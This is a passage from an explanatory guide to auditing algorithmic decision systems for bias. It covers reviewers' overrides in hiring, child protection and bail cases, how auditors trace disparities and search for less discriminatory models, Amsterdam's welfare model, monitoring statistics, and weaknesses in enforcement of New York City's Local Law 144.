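The other candidates were so similar that a participant lost nothing in quality by using the AI to break the tie. The experiment is therefore a good model of decisions between close candidates, but it is a poor guide to what reviewers do when the AI prefers someone clearly worse. The similarity may also explain some of the difference from the Commission's experiment, in which applicants differed visibly and participants had money at stake. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

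Data on recruiters' behaviour are more favourable. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the balance between men and women among the candidates whom recruiters viewed or contacted, with higher scores meaning more equal treatment. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters chose among them, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched by hand scored highest. But recruiters who use recommendations may differ from those who skip them, so the AI may not have caused that last improvement.

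### Whether explanations help reviewers notice bias

In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to choose one job candidate from each of 20 pairs without AI, then 20 pairs with it, then 20 more without it. When a pair included a man and a woman, the AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Half of the participants also received a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have chosen candidate B if B's education had been better.

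Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to this rate. Only 8 of the 294 participants whose data the researchers kept reported noticing any systematic bias. In the final round, people who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex the AI had favoured, while those who had seen them leaned the other way. This reversal, found in a subsample of 130 people, replaced one bias with another, so it does not mean that explanations made anyone fairer.

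The explanations were false because the AI chose by sex and would have rejected candidate B however good B's education was. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers react to plausible but false explanations, and true ones might have worked better. It also suggests that an auditor should not rely on reviewers to find this kind of bias. Reviewers see one case at a time, and each recommendation can look reasonable even when the pattern across hundreds of cases is plainly discriminatory.

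In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people without relevant expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The difference in each participant's accuracy between Black and white parole candidates averaged 27 points when they decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the chart as well.

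However, each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, would show an average accuracy gap between races of about 27 points with 8 cases, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The growing number of cases would therefore produce roughly the reported improvement without any change in behaviour. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of this kind, but equal numbers of cases would have been a better safeguard. People also agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (57%) as without it (59%).

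### Overrides in child protection

Field studies report better results for human reviewers than most experiments do. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) studied a tool that scored calls to a child-maltreatment hotline and, because of a fault, showed staff some wrongly calculated scores for a time. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were affected. Racial and socio-economic disparities were also smaller than they would have been if the tool had decided alone. The fault worked like a large set of seeded cases, and an auditor who finds a similar fault in a deployer's incident records can use it to test the deployer's reviewers in the same way.

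Two randomised trials found that giving staff a score improved results for children. *A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, by Grimon and Mills, covered 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 29% lower when staff had the algorithm's support, and the benefits were greater for disadvantaged groups. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

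These trials compare staff who have a score with staff who do not. They are good evidence for giving staff the score, but they do not show whether the children would have done better or worse if staff had followed it every time.

### Overrides in the courts

Judges often override risk tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, finds little sign that judges rely on them too much. Some older evidence suggests that a tool's influence fades. In a 2018 study, Kentucky judges adjusted their decisions to a new tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. But *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), which compared bail cases with and without a recommendation, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases.

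Whether judges' overrides help seems to depend on the court and the tool. In Dane County, always following the tool would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found nearly the opposite in another US city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Their study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

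An average over all reviewers would hide that minority, but it is also easy to misidentify who belongs to it. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful 10% were about six people, and an employer with five reviewers could easily mistake luck for skill. The facts that reviewers respond to may be more informative than their individual scores. According to *Man and machine*, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which barely predicted misconduct. In another study covered by the review, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. An auditor can compare the reasons recorded for overrides with later outcomes, where those exist, and check whether reviewers accept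 the same reason as readily for one group as for another.

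## Tracing a disparity to its cause, fixing it and watching for its return

Once auditors have confirmed a gap between groups, they need to find which part of the process causes it, because a new model will not help if a filter or a reviewer is responsible. The example lender's impact ratio is 0.84 at the filter, 0.81 at the score and 0.97 at staff review. Removing the filter would raise the ratio for the model's recommendations from 0.68 to 0.81 if the people it refused would have scored as well as those it let through. Auditors can check this by running the 1,100 refused applications through the model. Suppose the model would recommend approving 90 of the 300 from group A and 320 of the 800 from group B. The recommendation rates without the filter would then be 77.5% and 60%, so removing it would raise the ratio only to 0.77.

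A real example comes from Upstart, a US lending platform whose model uses data on applicants' education. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, with or without Upstart's adjustments to the model's output, so the raw scores already differed. The monitors counted only applicants to whom at least one partner bank could have lent, so the banks' criteria could not explain the gap.

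Auditors separate the model's contribution to a disparity from the threshold's by dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the scores' standard deviation. In the earlier hiring example with bell-shaped scores, the result is 0.2 at every cut-off, so the impact ratio falls at higher cut-offs because of the threshold, not the model. Auditors measure the reviewers' contribution by comparing the recommendations with the final decisions.

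### From the score to the inputs

For a scorecard, the gap between two groups' average scores is exactly the sum of the contributions from each input. An input's contribution is its points multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages for that input.

| Input | Points | Group A average | Group B average | Contribution to the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 0.5 per $1,000 | $60,000 | $52,000 | 4 |
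| Credit history | 2 per year | 11 years | 8 years | 6 |
| Lives in district 1 | 5 | 80% | 20% | 3 |
| Total | | | | 13 |

For a complex model, auditors can compare the groups' average Shapley values, subject to the earlier cautions about baselines and correlated inputs. Retraining the model without an input tests more directly how removing it would affect the gap and the accuracy.

Some inputs stand in for a protected characteristic. The final report on Upstart, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes a close proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with such a characteristic. Predicting group membership is therefore not enough. Some of Upstart's inputs were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitors did not find that this was the main reason they predicted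 repayment. The lender's district variable is different:

| | Group A who would repay | Group B who would repay | Everyone who would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| District 1 | 3,840 of 4,800 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 77% |
| District 2 | 960 of 1,200 (80%) | 1,920 of 3,200 (60%) | 65% |

District predicts repayment for applicants as a whole but not within either group, so all its predictive value comes from group membership. A real lender could make this comparison only for people it had approved. Testing one input at a time can also miss proxies that a model builds by combining inputs. Relman Colfax acknowledge this limitation in their work.

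### What the records cannot settle

Auditors can rerun the system with changed inputs to learn how it uses credit history, but this does not show why group B has shorter credit histories. Its members may be younger, or other lenders may have turned them away. The table is consistent with both explanations.

A causal model can separate such explanations only if its assumptions are right. Someone has to decide which variables affect which, whether an unrecorded factor affects several of them, and which routes from group membership to the decision are acceptable. The last is a legal and moral judgement. Kareem and Çeliktaş had two experts independently draw a causal diagram for credit, and the diagrams matched on most points but not all. In their experiment, leaving out a real link hid the discrimination, but adding one that did not exist barely changed the result (44.5% instead of 43%), which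 is a reason to include doubtful links. They also propose that an organisation publish its diagram before using the system, so it cannot choose a convenient one afterwards.

Auditors often do not need to know the deeper cause of a disparity to recommend a remedy. Relman Colfax measured Upstart's disparities without adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion may have an alternative that causes less disparity.

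### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Equally accurate models can approve very different shares of a group, as in the lender example, so developers can search for one with a smaller disparity. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but argue that this rarely prevents a useful search. In some of their tests on real data, generating random variants of a model was enough to reduce the disparity without reducing performance.

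To search for a less discriminatory model, developers first set a minimum accuracy. They then retrain the model repeatedly, varying the random seed, the training sample or the settings, and discard every version below the minimum. Of the rest, they keep the one with the smallest disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type.

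*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a rule for when to stop searching, in answer to critics who object that the search could go on forever. If training another model costs c and each unit of reduced disparity is worth b, the developer can stop once the expected reduction from one more model is at most c/b. The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that reduction. Gains shrink quickly because, after 60 random tries, the next model has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. On public credit and housing data, the expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

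The model chosen by a search will look better than it is. If each model's measured gap has an independent random error of 1 point, the lowest of 60 equally biased models will appear about 2.3 points better than it really is. Auditors should therefore measure the chosen model again on data not used in the search. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a useless rule that approves exactly the right people in the old data, which gives it perfect accuracy there, and approves everyone in the new data, which gives it no disparity there.

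### How much accuracy to give up

Suppose the lender's search produces these candidates, tested on 10,000 applicants:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 80.1% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 79.6% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 79.3% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 78.5% | 0.81 |

Model 1 is more accurate than the current model and has a smaller disparity, and model 2 beats model 3 on both measures. Models 1, 2 and 4 form the trade-off curve, where reducing the disparity further means giving up some accuracy. The lender has no good reason to keep its current model, but it can reasonably ask how much accuracy it has to give up to reduce the disparity.

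Upstart and its monitors could not agree on which alternative models to accept. Relman Colfax proposed accepting any alternative whose accuracy falls within the current model's likely range. For the example lender, chance alone gives a range of about 79.2% to 80.8%, which would allow model 2. A rule requiring at least equal measured accuracy would allow only model 1. Upstart replied that the monitors' approach would reduce its models' accuracy too much. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* says Upstart adopted nearly all the monitors' other recommendations and offered its own alternative model, which they did not validate.

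The monitors warn that lenders who insist on exactly equal accuracy may rarely adopt an alternative, however much they test. This is a strong argument because future performance is less certain than a single test figure suggests. But two models tested on the same applicants can be compared more precisely than the range implies, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the cases where they disagree. The range could also allow accuracy to fall over time if each update could be slightly worse than the last. A lender can prevent this by setting the minimum from its most accurate model and keeping it there.

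The law does not settle the dispute. Relman Colfax concede that a court might side with Upstart. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost did not rule out an alternative. In court, the plaintiff usually has to find an alternative while knowing much less about the model than the company does. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines this problem. An internal auditor can ask management whether to switch to Model 2, which would make 40 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants than the current model but would raise the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.76.

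### Choosing a remedy

Dropping an input works best when it is a close proxy for a protected trait, such as the lender's district variable. If the input also helps predict the outcome, the model may recover it from other inputs or become less accurate. It can be better to replace such an input. For example, a lender that used college default rates, as Earnest did, could use applicants' own repayment records instead.

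Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. A common formula gives each case the weight

share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome ÷ share of people with both

For the example lender, a good payer in group B gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.72 / 0.24 = 1.2 and a defaulter in group B gets 0.7. In group A the weights are 0.9 and 1.4. Both groups then appear to repay at the same rate, 72%. This helps if the original difference came from biased records. If the difference is real, the model will tend to overestimate repayment in group B.

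Separate thresholds for each group can close a chosen gap almost completely, but US law severely limits them. With few exceptions, a lender may not use a protected characteristic in a credit model. Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. A lender can still move the threshold for everyone, then check the effect on each group.

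Changing the process may be simpler than changing the model. The lender could send applicants with short credit histories to an underwriter instead of refusing them automatically, a change that requires no group data. Withdrawing the system is the right remedy when nobody can make it acceptable, but then the auditor has to measure whatever replaces it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the analysis behind that account. The city shared its code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

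The model used 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or age, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city chose as its main metric the share of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. In a test on past applications, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

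The city reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. However, the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, widened.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better at finding errors. One likely reason for the extra investigations is that the city had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports says a higher threshold would have fixed this, but that it does not explain why the bias changed direction.

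The city's own evaluation was more positive. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claim conflicts with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no simultaneous results to compare it with. "Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias analysis. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, z would be only 1.4, so part of the reversal could be chance.

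The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, but that claim is based on tests done before the pilot.

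### Adjusting a vendor's output

A deployer that cannot retrain its vendor's model may try to correct the output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections for early warning systems. These systems predict which students will not complete their courses so that advisers can help them. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model used at an Ontario college, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and tested the corrections on 42,138 of them.

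The corrections mostly replaced some errors with others, though some changed almost nothing. One correction made the model almost equally good at recognising successful men and successful women, but the share of struggling women it missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. Another equalised the groups by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisers could see.

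Two of the corrections treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One correction raised the international figure to 96%, and the model then missed 77% of struggling international students, up from 56%. McConvey and colleagues say this favoured a group that was already advantaged. But advisers don't call students who are predicted to succeed, so the correction may also have harmed international students who needed help.

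When the researchers instead treated the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged, one of the two corrections cut the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, though it missed more struggling domestic students. The other changed no predictions. The exact figures may not apply to the college's real system, but a deployer should run the same checks by counting how many decisions a correction changes and recalculating both error rates for every group. McConvey and colleagues also recommend contracts that provide for regular audits, remedies when disparities exceed a limit, and a right to retraining when circumstances change.

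### Rating, assigning and retesting findings

Auditors rate a finding by how badly it harms people, how many it affects, whether the harm can be undone and how strong the evidence is. They rate a possible breach of the law high even if it affects few people. Each finding needs one owner with the power to fix it, a deadline and a test of whether the fix worked.

| Finding | Rating | Owner | Test before closing |
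| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filter refuses 20% of group B and 5% of group A, and nobody has shown that it predicts default | High | Head of lending | Rerun past cases without it, then check six months of new decisions |
| District is a close proxy for group membership | High | Head of modelling | Test the new model on unused data, including for new proxies |
| The log omits who changed the threshold | Medium | Credit operations manager | Trace three recent changes from request to approval |

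If the fault is in a vendor's model, the owner is still someone at the deployer, such as the contract manager. For a high-rated finding, the owner may need to act before the full repair is ready, for instance by suspending the filter. Management can accept a risk, but not a breach of the law, and a senior person should sign the decision and set a date for reconsidering it.

The auditors retest the system themselves, using the original metric and a pass mark set in advance. They also check other metrics and groups, because a correction can make matters worse for another group, as Amsterdam's did for parents. A revised policy or a vendor's assurance is not enough to close a finding about outcomes.

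### Monitoring between audits

The mix of applicants, the average score for each group and the share of records with no group recorded give early warning. Other indicators, such as the impact ratio at each step, overrides by group and successful appeals, measure decisions. Repayment data is the most informative, but it arrives months or years after the decision.

Monthly figures can reveal only large changes. The example lender gets about 500 applications a month from group A and 333 from group B, so the standard error of the gap in selection rates is √(0.75 × 0.25/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/333) = 3.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of being detected against a well-established baseline, a change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 9 points.

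| Data | Standard error of the gap | Smallest change the lender is likely to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 3.4 points | 9.4 points |
| One quarter | 1.9 points | 5.4 points |
| One year | 1.0 point | 2.7 points |

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Monthly tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising an alarm only when the gap is three standard errors above its baseline reduces the chance to under 2%, but a small, lasting increase may then go unnoticed for years.

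A cumulative sum chart is better at finding small increases because it adds them up. Let z be the month's gap minus the baseline gap, divided by the standard error. Each month the auditor calculates

new total = previous total + z − 0.5

and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A total above 5 is an alarm. If the gap rises permanently by 3.4 points, this chart takes about ten months on average to raise an alarm, compared with about 44 for the three-standard-error rule. With no real change, either rule would give a false alarm less than once in 50 years for a single indicator. The stopping rule by Hays and colleagues uses another approach, "anytime-valid" statistics, whose guarantees hold however often someone looks at the results. They apply it to model searches, but the same kind of statistics can be used for monitoring.

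Some events should trigger a new audit without waiting for an alarm:

- A vendor or developer changes the model. Upstart updated its model before its monitors had finished testing the old version, so they recommended repeating the tests for every update.
- The population changes. International enrolment at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold from 2009 to 2019, and in 2024 Canada capped student visas. A model trained before either change would face different applicants afterwards.
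- Someone changes a threshold, a filter or the reviewers' instructions.
- Complaints or successful appeals cluster in one group.

The deployer should log the date of every such change. In Barcelona, the gap between men and women shrank over five years and nobody could say why.

Before a model update goes live, the deployer can run past applications through both versions. This is far more sensitive than waiting for monthly figures. Suppose the lender reruns last year's 4,000 applications from group B, and the new version turns 100 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals. The selection rate falls by only 1.25 points, too little for even a year of monitoring to detect reliably. But the comparison gives z = (100 − 50)/√150 = 4.1, so the lender can investigate before the new version refuses anyone.

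## Where audits fall short in practice

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, so its Local Law 144 provides the longest record of how audits work under a legal mandate. Employers must publish a summary of each yearly audit and tell candidates that they use the tool, or face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no limit on bias, so an employer whose audit reports an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

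Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, some of whom said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

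### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and only some would be breaches.

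| Why a search might find nothing | Would it be a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit and kept the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
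| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 who replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. Avoiding the tools may not help applicants, since the law doesn't require an audit of the managers who screen them instead.

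The search came only a few months after the law took effect and mostly covered employers that recruit Cornell graduates. A later, wider search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By November 2024, they had found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but they could find 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had from 2023.

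### What the city missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law mainly by responding to complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved. The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

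The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. Researchers had already listed all 32 companies as having published an audit. If the department missed problems in those audits, it was unlikely to find employers that had published nothing. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

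The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, get technical help and check whether employers renew their audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducts many of these audits and gains business when employers expect stricter enforcement.

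WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions. Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The added capacity weakens the department's argument about resources, but it is not evidence that any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144.

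The city has had trouble overseeing its own systems too. The Comptroller found in a follow-up review that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2023 audit. It had no complete inventory of its AI tools, and risk assessments were optional for agencies, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city says its latest annual report documents a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess agencies' tools and take public complaints, was due by June 2026. In August, City Hall said only that it was moving ahead with the office and had budgeted for six posts.

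### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor, but according to interviews for *Auditing Work*, some employers did early audits in-house and argued that another department counted as independent. Outside auditors had conflicts of interest too. Many worked for companies they already knew, and some sold advice along with the audit. In financial auditing, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids auditors to sell certain other services to a company they audit. An auditor who helped set up a process has a reason not to report its faults, though one interviewee argued, plausibly, that helping clients manage their data made for a better audit.

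Internal auditors draw their salaries from the organisation they audit, so the best available safeguard is for them not to report to the people whose work they check. The board's audit committee, rather than, say, the head of lending, should appoint the head of audit, set their pay and receive the full report.

An organisation can also have an outside auditor judge the evidence from its internal team's tests, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls indirect verification. This costs less than a separate outside audit but carries a greater risk of rubber-stamping. The auditor can reduce that risk by choosing a few tests without notice and repeating them on the original records.

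### Auditors who misread the figures

Some published audits contain basic errors. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants, although all three figures were in the same table. One audit client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is. Other clients, according to an auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work*, collected no data on ethnicity or gender and concluded that their tools could not be biased.

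Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested how well people without technical training can use a fairness tool. They built a dashboard that displayed four bias metrics for an artificial job-matching system, and recruited 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age or gender, and named the group that was worst off. Forty-two of the 70 answered correctly, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

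Participants also took a test on what the figures meant. The median score was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards, and these scores did not predict who would identify the right group. The dashboard gave every group a fairness score, so a participant could find the lowest without knowing what it measured. Familiarity with fairness metrics correlated more strongly with confidence (0.51) than with test scores (0.20). The paper appears to get a metric backwards at one point, describing a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although the dashboard correctly flags low ratios.

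The participants were new to the tool, spent about 15 minutes on the tasks and had nothing at stake, so trained auditors should do better. But a head of audit should not judge competence by how comfortable staff feel with the numbers. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short questions with checkable answers into the tool. An audit department could also give its team a practice dataset that contains a known disparity and a known calculation error. If the team misses either, it needs a statistician before it starts on the real system.

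### Results that stay private

Several audit firms told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation of Local Law 144 is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published figures could cost far more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, only nine were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Either selective publication or faulty measurement would explain the difference. Selective publication can't have filtered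 out every bad result, because just over half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Published results can also disappear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors posting a new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. They recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions.

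Internal audit reports are usually confidential, so the equivalent safeguard is a register of findings that management cannot edit. The audit committee should see every entry, including the ones management disputes. Lawyers may advise more secrecy. The law firm DLA Piper, for example, suggests that employers consider a "privileged" review of their bias audits by outside counsel, which generally means one they can try to keep out of court. An organisation is entitled to confidential legal advice, but it should still keep an ordinary record of what the auditors measured and what management did about it, so that the next auditor doesn't have to start again.

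### Choosing the sample that passes

An auditor who worked on New York City's Local Law 144 said the city's guidance barely mentions how to select data, and that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said their own firm would not do this, but readers could not detect it from a published table.

A tool can easily pass an audit if the auditor can choose which month's data to use. Suppose the passing impact ratio is 0.8, and a tool selects 50% of one group and 38% of another, a ratio of 0.76. If 200 people from each group apply every month, the tool has about a one-in-three chance of passing in any single month, and a 99% chance of passing in at least one month of the year. If the auditor has to use the whole year's data, the chance of passing falls to about 6%.

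Selection can also happen without intent to deceive. One interviewee said some clients provided little data at first, then gave full access once the early results suggested a problem. If clients supply more data only after a bad result, auditors can correct results that were bad by chance but not those that were good by chance.

As a safeguard, the auditor should set the metric, period, exclusions and pass mark in a plan before the audit. The auditor should then draw the sample from the decision log without help from the system's owner, and report every test, including abandoned ones. A reviewer can then compare the report with the plan.

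### Meeting a standard without achieving its aim

Even a detailed standard can make a weak audit look sound if it is badly written. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a US standard for software that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a particular person. Forensic laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases. One purpose of the standard is to make each laboratory establish which kinds of sample the software is reliable enough to be used on.

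A review of five laboratory reports from New York City, Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland found that all could pass as meeting the standard, but none used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample. Maryland's laboratory reported that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests, and described the software's performance as expected.

Much of the problem lay in how the laboratories tested the software. In real cases, an analyst estimates how many people's DNA is in a sample and enters the number. New York's analysts underestimated it for 25 of 40 five-person samples, which caused some of the software's errors. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number, so their tests left out a common source of error. New York's report said that trained analysts would notice and correct certain mistakes, but the laboratory had not tested whether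 they would. This resembles an audit that tests a hiring model but only assumes that managers will catch its errors.

Colorado's report suggests that the software's developer did part or all of the audit. The report carries the developer's copyright, and according to a memo, the developer submitted the summary and data.

The standard's wording permits all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which they can do in a sentence. It also requires samples that represent the laboratory's real cases, but not a description of those cases or a definition of acceptable performance.

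Jin and colleagues deliberately interpreted the standard as loosely as its wording allows, and an accreditor might be stricter. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's claims to follow it. The study therefore shows what the standard would allow, not that it made audits worse. The researchers recommend that standards state who must do each task, the minimum they must do and the steps in between. For a hiring tool, "consider bias" could become "calculate selection rates for every job, set the pass mark beforehand, and list the jobs for which nobody may use the tool".

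In *US v. Ortiz* and *US v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results from DNA analysis software because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own tests had established. The defendants benefited because these internal audits had stated where the software should not be used.

### Leaving out the system's purpose

An auditor can run every test correctly and still approve a system that should not exist. Ragnedda and Ruiu call one form of this "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and an audit of that target makes the original choice seem authoritative, even if nobody intends it to. An audit of the health-care algorithm described earlier could have made the choice to predict costs instead of illness seem authoritative in the same way.

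Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to establish who chose the objective, who controls the data and the model, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can get a decision corrected. They point out that a system can save an agency money by shifting work to the public. Suppose a fraud check saves staff 2,000 hours a year but makes 1,000 honest claimants each spend three hours collecting documents. An audit of the agency's costs would show a saving, although staff and claimants together would spend 1,000 more hours.

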